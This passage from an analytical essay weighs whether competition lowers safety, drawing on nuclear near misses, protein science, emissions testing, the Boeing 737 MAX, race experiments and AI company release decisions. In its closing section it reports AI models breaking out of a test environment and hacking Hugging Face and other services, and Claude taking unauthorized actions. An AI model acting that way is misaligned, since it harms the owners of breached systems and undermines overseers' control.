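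Smoke from burning cities could also block sunlight and cause a nuclear winter, in which crops fail over much of the world. More explosions would produce more smoke. Liu and colleagues therefore treat a state's decision to keep weapons that risk a nuclear winter, instead of a "winter-safe" deterrent, as a separate choice. A state trying to match a rival's warheads, or to destroy them before launch, will probably want more than a winter-safe force.

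### Vulnerability: always ready, never by mistake

According to SIPRI, just over half of the deployed warheads, about 2,100 to 2,200, are on ballistic missiles kept on high alert. Nearly all belong to Russia and the United States. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, so a president who wanted to launch before the enemy's warheads landed would have only minutes to decide whether a warning was real. The decision is this rushed only because a rival could destroy the missiles on the ground.

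In the 1950s, American planners feared that a surprise attack would kill the president or cut his communications before he could order a response. President Eisenhower therefore gave certain commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons in an emergency. The National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) dates his approval of the instructions to late 1959.

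*First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) published the instructions, apart from passages that are still secret. They covered a nuclear attack on the United States and also a major assault on large American forces abroad, even one using only conventional weapons. If Soviet-led armies had suddenly overrun American troops in West Germany, the American commander in Europe could have started a nuclear war without reaching the president.

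Eisenhower saw the danger that someone might assume this authority "through accident or misinformation", so he tightened the wording and wanted only six or seven commanders to read it. He trusted those commanders and thought a rapid response might require more delegation. According to Burr, the risk seemed tolerable because Eisenhower didn't expect Soviet leaders to bring about their own destruction.

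The authority to use nuclear weapons apparently spread further than Eisenhower intended. Communications between Washington and the Pacific headquarters in Hawaii regularly failed for part of the day. Daniel Ellsberg, who studied nuclear command there for RAND, later reported that Admiral Harry Felt had passed similar authority down to his own subordinates, who often couldn't reach Hawaii either. This created a latent risk that would matter only if a storm or a broken cable cut the link during a crisis.

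Presidents Kennedy and Johnson seem to have kept Eisenhower's instructions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*. The U.S. Department of State's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* covers a case where a nuclear attack has hit the United States and the head of Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, can't contact the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Censors have removed the words that explain what happens next.

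Delegation is one answer to what the political scientist Peter Feaver called the "always/never" dilemma. War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, describes this as the need for weapons to always launch when a legitimate authority gives the order and never launch otherwise. The two goals conflict. A weapon that needs a code is harder to steal or misuse, but it is useless if everyone who knows the code is dead. Fear of a surprise attack makes "always" seem more urgent, so a state accepts more risk of a launch without a legitimate order.

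American officers made that choice openly when engineers proposed coded locks, now known as permissive action links. In 1960, members of a congressional committee had visited NATO airfields and found aircraft on the runway with live nuclear weapons aboard and German or Turkish pilots in the cockpits. At one German airfield, the only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. The sentry said he would shoot the pilot if he tried to take off without permission, and Harold Agnew, a weapons scientist travelling with the group, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

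The Joint Chiefs objected that no single device could improve both safety and readiness, and they thought readiness mattered more. The military accepted the locks when it realised they would let it spread weapons out in a crisis without losing control of them. But in 1974, during a confrontation between Greece and Turkey, the defence secretary discovered that many shorter-range weapons still had no coded locks. Bruce Blair, a former missile officer, said that Strategic Air Command had set the unlock code for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros. The Air Force replied that nobody had ever used that code to enable a missile, which does not directly contradict Blair's claim.

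The Soviet threat was one reason for weak control, but not the only one. The committee worried mostly about allies and thieves, and some of the resistance to locks probably came from ordinary dislike of outside interference. But the weapons were on those runways because NATO expected a Soviet attack, and the argument against locking them was that the attack might come quickly.

### Exposure: armed bombers overhead

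Bombers on the ground were easy targets, so from around 1960 Strategic Air Command kept some in the air at all times with hydrogen bombs on board. This protected the bombers but exposed everyone under their routes to the risk of an accident.

On 24 January 1961 a B-52 on one of these flights broke up near Goldsboro, North Carolina, killing three of its eight crew. It was carrying two hydrogen bombs, each roughly 250 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima. One bomb hit a muddy field at high speed and broke apart. The other landed by parachute, almost intact.

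In 1969, Parker Jones, who supervised weapons safety at the Sandia laboratory, reviewed the accident. The aircraft's break-up had started the arming sequence in the parachute bomb, much as a deliberate release would have. One low-voltage switch, still set to "safe", prevented an explosion. Jones thought a short circuit during the break-up could plausibly have bypassed that switch, and concluded that the bomb wasn't safe enough for airborne alert.

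The other safeguards at Goldsboro failed together, though a defender of the design could count the accident as a success because the switch worked. Suppose a bomb has four safeguards, each with a 10% chance of failing in an accident. If they fail independently, all four will fail in only one accident in 10,000. If one event, such as the break-up of the aircraft, defeats three of them at once, the chance that all four fail is one in ten.

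Two more bombers carrying four hydrogen bombs each crashed, at Palomares in Spain in 1966 and near Thule in Greenland in 1968. Conventional explosives in some of the bombs went off and scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear explosion. Strategic Air Command stopped the armed flights after Thule. By then it had missiles in protected silos and the Navy had more on submarines, so the United States relied less on airborne bombers to survive an attack. The Cold War continued for another two decades, which shows that rivals can remove a particular exposure without first ending their rivalry.

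### Response: three false alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at the American warning centre in Colorado and at other command posts showed a huge Soviet missile attack because data for simulating an attack had got into the live warning system. Fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command aircraft, though the president was not aboard. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found no missiles and called off the alert within minutes.

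On 3 June 1980, displays at Strategic Air Command showed two missiles approaching and, seconds later, 200. Bomber crews started their engines. But satellites and radars showed nothing, and the numbers on the displays kept changing in ways that made no sense. Engineers traced the fault to a cheap computer chip. The system constantly sent test messages reporting zero missiles, and the broken chip was replacing some of the zeros with twos. The system had no routine check for corrupted messages.

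On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported one American missile launch and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, couldn't check this in time with ground radars, which couldn't detect missiles until they rose above the horizon. He reported the alarm as false, reasoning that the Americans wouldn't start a war with five missiles and that the system was new and unreliable. He later said he hadn't been sure. The satellites had mistaken sunlight on high clouds for rocket flames.

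Independent sensors stopped the two American alarms, and one man's judgement stopped the Soviet one. None of the three faults had much to do with rivalry, since chips fail and clouds reflect sunlight in peaceful times too. Rivalry affects what people make of the fault. Suppose a warning system gives one false alarm a year and never misses a real attack. If an officer thinks the chance of an attack on any given day is one in 100,000, the probability that an alarm is real is about 0.4%. In a crisis he might put the daily chance at one in 100, and the probability becomes

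0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99/365) = 79%.

Petrov's alarm came less than four weeks after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, at a time when Soviet leaders seriously feared an American first strike. The same warning of five missiles would have been easier to disbelieve ten years earlier.

### Do organisations learn to be safe?

Researchers disagree about whether organisations can run hazardous systems such as nuclear forces safely for long. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems are so complex, and failures spread through them so quickly, that serious accidents will eventually happen. Todd La Porte and other researchers at Berkeley studied organisations with surprisingly few accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. These high-reliability organisations put safety first, had backups for important parts, trained constantly,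 and let junior people stop an operation that looked wrong.

Scott Sagan compared the two views in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using records of American nuclear forces, and found a long series of close calls. These forces should have been a favourable case for the Berkeley view, because they had plenty of money, strict discipline and an overwhelming reason to avoid accidents.

On 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm, which also sounded at other airfields. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring triggered the wrong alarm, the one that ordered nuclear-armed fighters to take off. The pilots knew there would be no drills during the crisis, so they thought war had begun. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway and flashing his lights.

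The Thule crash shows how a backup can add danger. The bomber had been circling over an early-warning radar base so that its crew could report whether the base still existed if the base's communications failed. If the bomber had hit the base and one of its bombs had exploded, headquarters would have lost contact with the radar and the aircraft at the same moment, and detectors would have signalled a nuclear explosion. These signs would all have pointed to a Soviet attack.

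Sagan also doubted that the organisations learned enough from such incidents. Officers protecting their careers tended to blame individuals and leave the design unchanged, and some incidents were never reported to their superiors. Secrecy hid each unit's mistakes from other units and from outside critics. Rivalry makes this worse by increasing both secrecy and the demand for readiness.

La Porte replied that Sagan had set up a straw man. The Berkeley group had described how certain organisations achieve unusual reliability, without claiming that every well-funded organisation would. That is a fair answer, and both sides could be right, because the organisations they studied differ in how much they can learn from experience. A carrier crew launches and lands aircraft thousands of times a year and sees its mistakes immediately. Operators of nuclear warning systems rarely see a convincing false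 alarm and have never seen a real attack, so they have far less to learn from.

The organisations learned from these incidents, but slowly. After the 1979 alarm the Air Force built a separate site for testing warning software, which dealt with that fault but not with the chip that failed seven months later. Weapons designers adopted a much stricter standard, under which an accident should have less than a one-in-a-million chance of causing a nuclear explosion. But the services kept many older bombs in use for well over a decade after engineers at Sandia began urging that they be refitted or retired. In 1990 a panel under the physicist Sidney Drell reported that some warheads were less safe than their designers had believed, according to new computer models.

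### Did nuclear weapons keep the peace?

The best argument against calling this race a source of catastrophic risk is that it may have prevented catastrophes. The great powers began two world wars within 25 years and have not fought a third in the eight decades since. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz thought nuclear weapons were the main reason. Leaders had often started wars expecting to win with few losses, and no one can expect that against an enemy who could destroy their cities even after losing the war.

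On this view, some of the vulnerabilities were useful. Keeping forces on high alert made it harder for Soviet leaders to escape retaliation by striking first. The economist Kenneth Boulding, whom Liu and colleagues quote, went further, observing that weapons with no chance of going off would deter nobody. An advisory group to US Strategic Command wrote in 1995 that it could help if some elements seemed "potentially 'out of control'".

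Boulding's remark conflates two probabilities. To deter a nuclear attack, a state's weapons must be likely to go off after the attack, but a chance that they will go off in a crash in North Carolina doesn't help. The remark is more convincing about smaller provocations. Few people would believe a calm promise to destroy the world over Berlin, so the fear that a crisis might get out of control may have made both sides more careful.

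The long peace may have other explanations. The political scientist John Mueller argued that memories of the Second World War and satisfaction with the post-war order would have kept the peace even without nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons also haven't stopped all fighting between the states that own them. India and Pakistan fought in 1999 and again in May 2025, when India attacked air and missile bases that probably had nuclear roles. SIPRI's director says such events challenge the logic of deterrence. But both countries took steps to avoid escalation, as deterrence theory would predict.

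Even if deterrence works, it may not require an arms race. Kristensen and colleagues note that no country apart from the United States and Russia currently sees a need for more than a few hundred warheads. Defenders of larger arsenals can answer that the United States was also protecting its allies, and that a small force is easier to destroy in a first strike. These arguments might justify more than a few hundred warheads, but it is much harder to justify 70,300.

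Whether the bargain was worth it depends on the chance of nuclear war. Suppose that, without nuclear weapons, a great-power war would kill 60 million people every 50 years, or 1.2 million a year on average. Suppose also that nuclear weapons prevent all such wars, but that a nuclear war would kill 1.2 billion. The weapons then save lives on average only if the chance of nuclear war is below

1.2 million / 1.2 billion = 0.1% a year.

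Anyone who thinks a nuclear war might end civilisation for good should demand a much lower figure.

### Safe or lucky?

Eighty years without a nuclear war is only weak evidence that the risk was as low as the break-even level of 0.1% a year. The chance of getting through those 80 years would have been 92% at that level and 45% at 1% a year. Someone who began by thinking the two risk levels equally likely should now be about 67% confident in the lower one, which leaves a one-in-three chance that the risk was ten times as high.

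Near misses can provide more evidence of whether the arms race was safe or we were lucky. If it was safe, we would expect most incidents to have ended with several independent, purpose-built safeguards still working. We would also expect investigators to have found and fixed the causes, so that similar incidents became rarer even in tense years. If we were lucky, we would expect incidents to have ended without disaster only because of a single safeguard or something nobody had planned, such as an officer reaching a runway in time.

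Nuclear near misses differ in how much their safe outcome depended on luck. The American alarms of 1979 and 1980 look fairly safe, because satellites and radars were available to check the warnings and they worked. Luck seems to have prevented disaster at Goldsboro and Volk Field. Petrov's alarm is harder to classify. His job was to use his judgement, but another officer might have passed the warning on as real. Some specialists on Soviet forces doubt that his superiors would have launched on satellite data alone, though this cannot be tested.

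The known cases are also a biased sample. Petrov's story became public only in the 1990s, after the Soviet Union collapsed, and Jones's review of Goldsboro stayed secret until 2013. Britain and France no longer disclose the size of their arsenals, let alone their accidents. Outsiders have almost no record of false alarms in China, India, Pakistan or North Korea.

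## Evidence on whether competition lowers safety in firms, science and experiments

Nuclear history includes only a handful of near misses, and there is no version of the Cold War without a rival to compare them with. Laboratories and garages are better for testing whether competitors take less care, because there are thousands of them and some face much more competition than others. Much less harm is at stake, though, so studies of them can show that the effect exists but not how strong it would be with a dangerous technology.

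### Rushed proteins

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, usually by growing a crystal of the protein, firing X-rays at it and fitting a model to the resulting pattern. They deposit their results in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that scores each structure on measures such as how much detail the X-ray data show and how well the model fits the data. These scores reflect how well a team did the work, not how interesting the protein is.

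In *Race to the Bottom* (2025), the economists Hill and Stein analysed 20,434 structures, each the first of its protein in the archive. Scientists have a good reason to want to be first. Hill and Stein's *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2025) found that teams that lose such a race get 21% fewer citations.

Hill and Stein expected the most promising proteins to attract the most rivals, and therefore the most haste. They predicted how often other scientists would cite each structure, using only facts known beforehand, such as which organism the protein came from and how many earlier papers had been written about it. They compared structures at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with those at the 10th. The more promising structures were nearly 4 percentage points more likely to end up in a race, from a base of about 6%. Teams finished these structures about two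 and a half months sooner, and the structures' quality was 0.7 standard deviations lower.

To check whether promising proteins are simply harder to solve, Hill and Stein adjusted for the size of the molecule, since large proteins are harder to crystallise and model. Size predicted quality well, but adjusting for it reduced the effect by only about 10%.

Hill and Stein's better check compares ordinary laboratories with structural-genomics groups, which had less reason to race. Governments and other funders have paid these groups to solve a wide range of proteins and put the structures in the archive. The groups publish papers on 19% of their structures, compared with 83% for other laboratories. If difficulty explained the whole pattern, quality should fall just as steeply in both groups as proteins became more promising. Quality fell in both, but it fell about 0.4 standard deviations further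 in the ordinary laboratories, a difference equal to roughly 60% of their total decline. Hill and Stein think this understates the effect of competition, because the structural-genomics groups may compete a little too. The other 40% could also reflect difficulty that protein size doesn't capture.

One result fits less well with the claim that competition lowers quality. Structures that actually ended up in a race were no worse, on average, than others of similar size. Hill and Stein reply that scientists respond to the race they fear, while the archive records only the races that happened. That is plausible, since a scientist who rushes because of an imaginary competitor may produce a bad structure even though the archive shows no race. But it means the case for the claim depends heavily on the structural-genomics comparison and on a survey.

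In the survey, Hill and Stein asked 309 structural biologists to imagine that they had promising early results. They told some, chosen at random, that another team was almost certainly working on the same thing, and told the rest that probably nobody was. Those with a rival said they would finish in 11 months instead of 17. They also planned fewer checks, such as repeating key experiments, but an index of six checks fell by only 3.4%. In a larger survey of 8,237 scientists, competition shortened the planned time in every field and reduced the planned checks in most. So scientists expect competition to make them much faster but only slightly less careful, perhaps because they would work longer hours or put other projects aside. They may also have been reluctant to admit that they would skip checks.

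Later teams recovered about three quarters of the lost quality, but usually by growing a new crystal and starting again. Hill and Stein estimate that this has cost between 1.5 and 8.8 billion dollars since 1971.

### Garages that pass dirty cars

New York State licenses private garages to test car emissions at a fixed price. The garages earn much more from repairs than from tests, and a driver whose car fails is 11% less likely to come back the next year. A garage can avoid losing customers this way by cheating, for example by clearing the fault codes from the car's computer shortly before the test.

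In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) examined 28 million tests at 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010. They found that each extra garage within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points, after adjusting for the neighbourhood and for the car's mileage, age and model. Only about 7% of cars failed, so this increase amounts to passing slightly more than one in every hundred cars that would otherwise have failed.

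Competition is a convincing explanation for why garages in crowded areas passed more cars, though there could be other reasons, such as garages picking up tricks from each other. Police forces, universities, utilities and similar bodies owned 442 of the garages and used them to test only their own vehicles. These garages had no customers to lose, and they didn't become more lenient when other garages were nearby. The effect was stronger for older cars, whose computers make the cheating easier, and weak for luxury cars, whose owners seldom switch garages. New garages, which had few regular customers, responded to competition most.

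Competition isn't the main explanation for the cheating, though. Earlier studies in California, Mexico and New York estimated that garages fraudulently passed between 20% and 50% of the cars that should have failed, and one more nearby competitor raises that share only a little.

Car manufacturers have cheated on emissions too. Volkswagen fitted its cars with software that detected official tests and reduced emissions during them. Sunil Chopra and his co-authors compared the emissions of many models with the competition each faced and concluded that fiercer competition leads to more cheating, according to Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat*.

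### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, a system called MCAS kept pushing the nose down because a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

In 2020, the final report of the House of Representatives' transportation committee named production pressure as one of five main themes and traced it to competition with Airbus. In December 2010, Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its A320 with more efficient engines. The following summer, American Airlines, until then a loyal Boeing customer, ordered 260 Airbus jets. Boeing had been considering a completely new aircraft but decided to put larger engines on the 737 instead because that would be quicker. The engines changed how the aircraft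 handled, so Boeing added MCAS to compensate.

Airlines also wanted to avoid paying for simulator training. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots who already flew older 737s needed it. According to the committee, Boeing staff worried in 2013 that describing MCAS as a new function might lead to more training, and Boeing later got regulators to agree to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. This is fairly direct evidence, because Boeing's own records show commercial reasons for playing down a hazard.

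The committee's other themes were mistaken technical assumptions, concealment, conflicts of interest and Boeing's influence over its regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). For example, Boeing assumed that pilots would react to a malfunction within four seconds, although one of its own test pilots had taken more than ten in a simulator. In 2019 the National Transportation Safety Board also criticised Boeing's assumptions about pilots, who had to deal with several alarms at once in the accidents. The Transportation Department's inspector general concentrated on weak oversight. The FAA had let Boeing employees do much of the certification work, and key FAA engineers didn't find out when Boeing made MCAS more powerful during flight testing.

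Rivalry explains Boeing's schedule and its determination to avoid pilot training better than it explains the use of a single sensor. Airbus was competing just as hard for the same customers, and the A320neo has no similar crash record. In *Flying Blind* (2021), the journalist Peter Robison blames the crashes on a change in Boeing's culture after its 1997 merger with McDonnell Douglas, a competitor. If he is right, a merger that reduced competition also contributed to the crashes.

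### People playing a race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han used a game to test whether competition lowers safety. They recruited people online and paired them, with each person playing a company in a technology race. Their main analysis covers 338 participants.

In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also earned more points immediately. If the players chose differently, the Unsafe player got 2.4 points and the Safe player got 0.6. If they chose the same, each got 2 points for Unsafe or 1 for Safe. After the fifth round, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. When the game ended, the player who had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

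The winner, but not the loser, could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a cap of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. For example, a winner who chose Unsafe in half the rounds under the 60% cap had a 30% chance of losing everything.

These rules strongly reward a small risk. If both players choose Safe for nine rounds, they tie and get 59 points each. If one player chooses Unsafe just once, that player wins outright. Even under the 90% cap, the chance of a setback is only 10%, so that player's expected score is about 99 points.

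Fernández Domingos and Han pre-registered their hypotheses, meaning they recorded them publicly before collecting the data. They expected players to choose Safe more often under a 90% cap than under a 60% cap, but from the second round on, players in both groups chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The researchers also expected people who took more risks in a separate gambling task to choose Unsafe more often, and this prediction was wrong too.

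The researchers added the 10% group later, after seeing that players weren't behaving as the model predicted. This group chose Unsafe 64% of the time, significantly more than the other groups. But the cap may not be the only reason for the difference, because the researchers ran the groups at different times and with different mixes of people. South Africans, for instance, made up 69% of the 10% group and 23% of the 60% group.

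The result in the title comes from exploratory analysis, in which researchers look for patterns they hadn't committed to testing in advance. The clearest pattern is that players copied their rivals. In one version of the analysis, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe more than doubled if the rival had just chosen it, which would raise a 50% chance to about 70%. People also often copy their partners in repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments, which makes this finding easier to believe.

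The evidence that falling behind makes players less safe is weaker. The effect is statistically significant in one version of the full analysis (*p* = 0.048) but not in another (*p* = 0.113), and it applies only when both players had chosen Safe in the previous round. When a player had just chosen Unsafe, being ahead was associated with slightly more Unsafe choices. In the pre-registered model, the effects of the rival's choice and of race position both narrowly miss the 5% significance threshold.

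Exploratory results like these justify another experiment, but they can't settle the question. A researcher who tests 20 patterns that aren't real will find, on average, one that passes the 5% test by luck. In most versions, the copying result is strong enough that luck alone probably doesn't explain it. The researchers acknowledge that it doesn't show that one player's choice caused the other's. Both players might have become bolder for the same reason, such as knowing that the game could soon end.

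The experiment also had no group without a rival, so it can't show whether competition itself made people less safe. Leonid Tiokhin and Maxime Derex made that comparison in a pre-registered research game in 2019. Players who competed to be first gathered less evidence before answering and made more mistakes than players who worked alone. The stakes were again small, and nobody outside either game could get hurt.

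"Intelligence Rising" is a more elaborate game in which people play the leaders of governments and technology companies as AI advances. In *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (2025), Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin, James Fox and Alexander Saeri drew on 43 games over four years. They report that races between the players tended to be destabilising, and that international agreements emerged repeatedly but were hard to make robust. These findings are the impressions of people who ran the games. There was no comparison group, and the rules were based on the assumption that AI could transform the world. The games are useful for finding ways a race could go wrong, but not for estimating how likely each one is.

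### Where safety has improved under competition

Airlines compete fiercely, and flying has become very safe. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra estimated in 2024 that the worldwide risk of dying on a commercial flight fell from one death per 350,000 passenger boardings in 1968–77 to one per 13.7 million in 2018–22. The United States let airlines choose their own fares and routes from 1978, and some people feared they would skimp on maintenance. In 1992, the economist Nancy Rose found no sign of this in the accident record, and found that safety had continued to improve.

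Some of the improvement seems to come from market pressure. Mark Mitchell and Michael Maloney (1989) found that an airline's share price fell after a crash that was its fault, but showed no significant reaction when the airline wasn't to blame. Investors evidently expected passengers and insurers to punish the airline responsible.

But much of the improvement came from better engines, warning systems and training. Regulators set minimum standards, and independent investigators publish the causes of crashes. Since 1976 American pilots have also been able to report mistakes confidentially to NASA. Airlines have a reason to cooperate on safety because one airline's crash can frighten another's passengers. Rose had also found in 1990 that less profitable airlines had more accidents, especially the smaller ones. So competition may reduce safety when it leaves an airline short of money. But the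 record shows that safety can improve rapidly for decades under strong competition.

Liability helped to make anaesthesia safer. In the early 1980s American anaesthetists paid very high insurance premiums because their mistakes could kill patients or leave them with brain damage. Their professional society began studying malpractice claims and found that better monitoring could have prevented many of the injuries. In 1986 it adopted monitoring standards for every operation. Deaths and premiums fell over the following years, though it is hard to say how much of this was due to the standards.

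### Visible quality, blame and time to learn

English hospitals are a good test of whether competition's effect on safety depends on what customers can see. In the 1990s hospitals competed for contracts partly on price, and nobody published their death rates. Carol Propper, Simon Burgess and Denise Gossage (2008) found that competition shortened waiting times, which everyone could see, but raised deaths from heart attacks. In 2006 the government gave patients a choice of hospital, with better information and fixed prices. Martin Gaynor, Rodrigo Moreno-Serra and Propper (2013) found that death rates then fell more where hospitals had more competitors.

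The two periods differed in both prices and information, so the studies can't show which mattered more. Critics of similar research also point out that heart attack patients rarely choose their hospital. But fixed prices can't be enough on their own, because New York's emissions tests had them too, and garages competed for customers by being more willing to pass their cars.

Customers who can judge quality will favor safer firms only if poor quality harms them too. Drivers could easily see which garages were lenient about emissions, and they chose those garages because other people would breathe most of the pollution. Airline passengers are themselves harmed in a crash, and investigators can usually work out who was responsible. In protein research, a team that rushes gets the credit for being first, while a later team has to redo the work.

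Customers also need time to learn about faults. Airlines make tens of millions of flights a year, so faults come to light and manufacturers can fix them before most passengers encounter them. This process was slow with the 737 MAX. Regulators left the aircraft flying after the first crash and grounded it for 20 months or more after the second. Boeing lost over 20 billion dollars, enough to make any manufacturer more careful, but only after the crashes had killed 346 people.

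Customers learn even less about the risk of rare disasters. Suppose one company has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and a more careful competitor has a 1 in 10,000 chance. There is a 98% chance that neither will have caused one after 20 years. Customers then couldn't tell from the companies' records which was safer, and the careless company would probably have been cheaper or faster. Inspectors could tell much sooner by examining each company's precautions, provided they were independent of the company, which inspectors at Boeing often were not.

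## Competition between AI companies

AI companies mostly write their own safety rules and decide for themselves when a model is ready for release. Most of the evidence on how rivalry affects those decisions comes from two American companies, OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude). They compete with each other and with Google, Meta and xAI for customers, researchers and investors.

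### Less time for testing

OpenAI spent about six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. Two years later, the Financial Times reported that staff and outside testers had only days to look for dangerous abilities in the company's newest models. The newspaper's sources blamed pressure to keep up with rivals. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. The tests may well be more efficient, but automated tests mostly find dangers that somebody has already thought of. One of GPT-4's testers told the newspaper that some of the model's dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months.

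When OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, its executives wanted to present the model before Google's annual developer conference, which opened a day later, according to the Wall Street Journal. Safety staff reportedly worked 20-hour days and had no time to double-check their results. They judged the model safe enough to release, but a later analysis reportedly found that it was more persuasive than OpenAI's internal standards allowed. OpenAI told the Washington Post that it hadn't cut corners, though it admitted the launch had been stressful.

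These reports rely heavily on unnamed insiders, some of whom may have had grievances. A public statement by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, is better evidence that a competitor changed the company's release schedule. In January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled the best American ones, Altman wrote on X that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". The statement doesn't show that OpenAI tested those models less, because its staff could have worked longer hours or postponed other projects, as structural biologists seem to do when they expect a rival.

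### Safety policies that mention rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which abilities make a model dangerous and what safeguards such a model needs. In April 2025 the company added that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Rodriguez (2026), a podcast host who wants binding rules for the whole industry, paraphrases the clause as "If someone else cuts corners, we might have to as well."

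That paraphrase leaves out OpenAI's conditions. The company said it would first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also said it would keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. If every company followed such a clause as written, none would be the first to relax its safeguards. But if one company is careless with its safeguards, the others may then partly relax theirs.

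The reasoning behind the clause is stronger for some dangers than others. If criminals can already get help with a cyberattack from a rival's model, refusing them the same help prevents little harm. But if a company could lose control of its own model, a second poorly controlled model adds to the danger from the first.

Anthropic had gone further than OpenAI by promising to pause the training of powerful models if their capabilities exceeded its ability to control them. It dropped that promise in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Semafor reported that under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if one developer stopped while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace.

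This is close to the leader's position in the basic race model, where a team can use the time its lead gives it for safety work, but not much more time than that. It is also the best documentary evidence that rivalry weakened a safety commitment, because Anthropic cited competition as a reason in its own policy. But a company that simply found the promise inconvenient could have given the same reason, and nobody knows whether Anthropic would have kept the promise once that became difficult.

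### The pauses of summer and autumn 2026

Within months, both companies stopped some of their work anyway. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, along with four other services. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release (Fortune, 2026). In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for successful attempts.

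OpenAI also delayed its largest planned reinforcement-learning run until 28 August, when, according to the company, new safety and security requirements were in place. Separately, it slowed work on a model called Astra because of the model's hacking abilities, although Astra had played no part in the July attack. Axios wrote that this might be the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing development of one of its models over such concerns.

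OpenAI wrote that stricter security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it didn't publish a total cost for these measures. According to SmarterX, OpenAI planned to expand its monitoring so that staff would hear about worrying behaviour within 30 minutes, which would take roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the monitored models.

A few days before OpenAI announced its training pause, Anthropic had insisted that its safety measures were good enough for it not to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). About two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some work too, after incidents involving its own models. It had stopped outside hacking tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, the riskier parts of their reinforcement learning. Most of that training had resumed by the time Axios published *Anthropic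 paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

Both companies were restraining themselves that summer, apparently because of their own accidents rather than each other's example. Anthropic kept quiet about its restraint, and in an assurance game a company can't be reassured by a rival's restraint if it doesn't know about it.

In September, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models after further incidents. On 28 September it also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. OpenAI later said the September pause came at a "real competitive cost", as quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Anthropic still released two new models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos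 5.2, in November, according to the Bulgarian report *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026).

The summer pauses don't seem to have driven many customers away from OpenAI. In October, a source told Reuters that OpenAI had told investors its growth had sped up since the launch of the original Astra, with annualised revenue reaching $50 billion. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) repeats the figure, which OpenAI gave while trying to raise money. Any customers lost because of GPT-6.1 would be hard to count, since nobody knows how many would have paid for it.

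The pauses show that a company can stop for a while even when it has close rivals. They are weaker evidence of how strong the competitive pressure was, because a company without competitors would also have had good reasons to stop after its software broke into someone else's computers, including lawsuits, angry politicians and the safety of its own systems.

### A delay without an accident

Anthropic's next decision is harder to explain that way. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had postponed pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as writing that the delay would last at least six weeks and that no incident had caused it. Anthropic wanted to improve the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches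 what its makers intend, and the security of its weights, the numbers it learns in training, which a thief would need in order to copy the model.

Anthropic can extend the delay to pretraining its next model if its safety work hasn't gone well enough by January, while smaller-scale research continues. It has also moved dozens of technical employees to safety and related work in recent months and is moving more than 100 others, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). The company is trying out a rule against using a record-setting model to improve the next generation's capabilities until 14 days after training ends, which gives people some time to study the model first.

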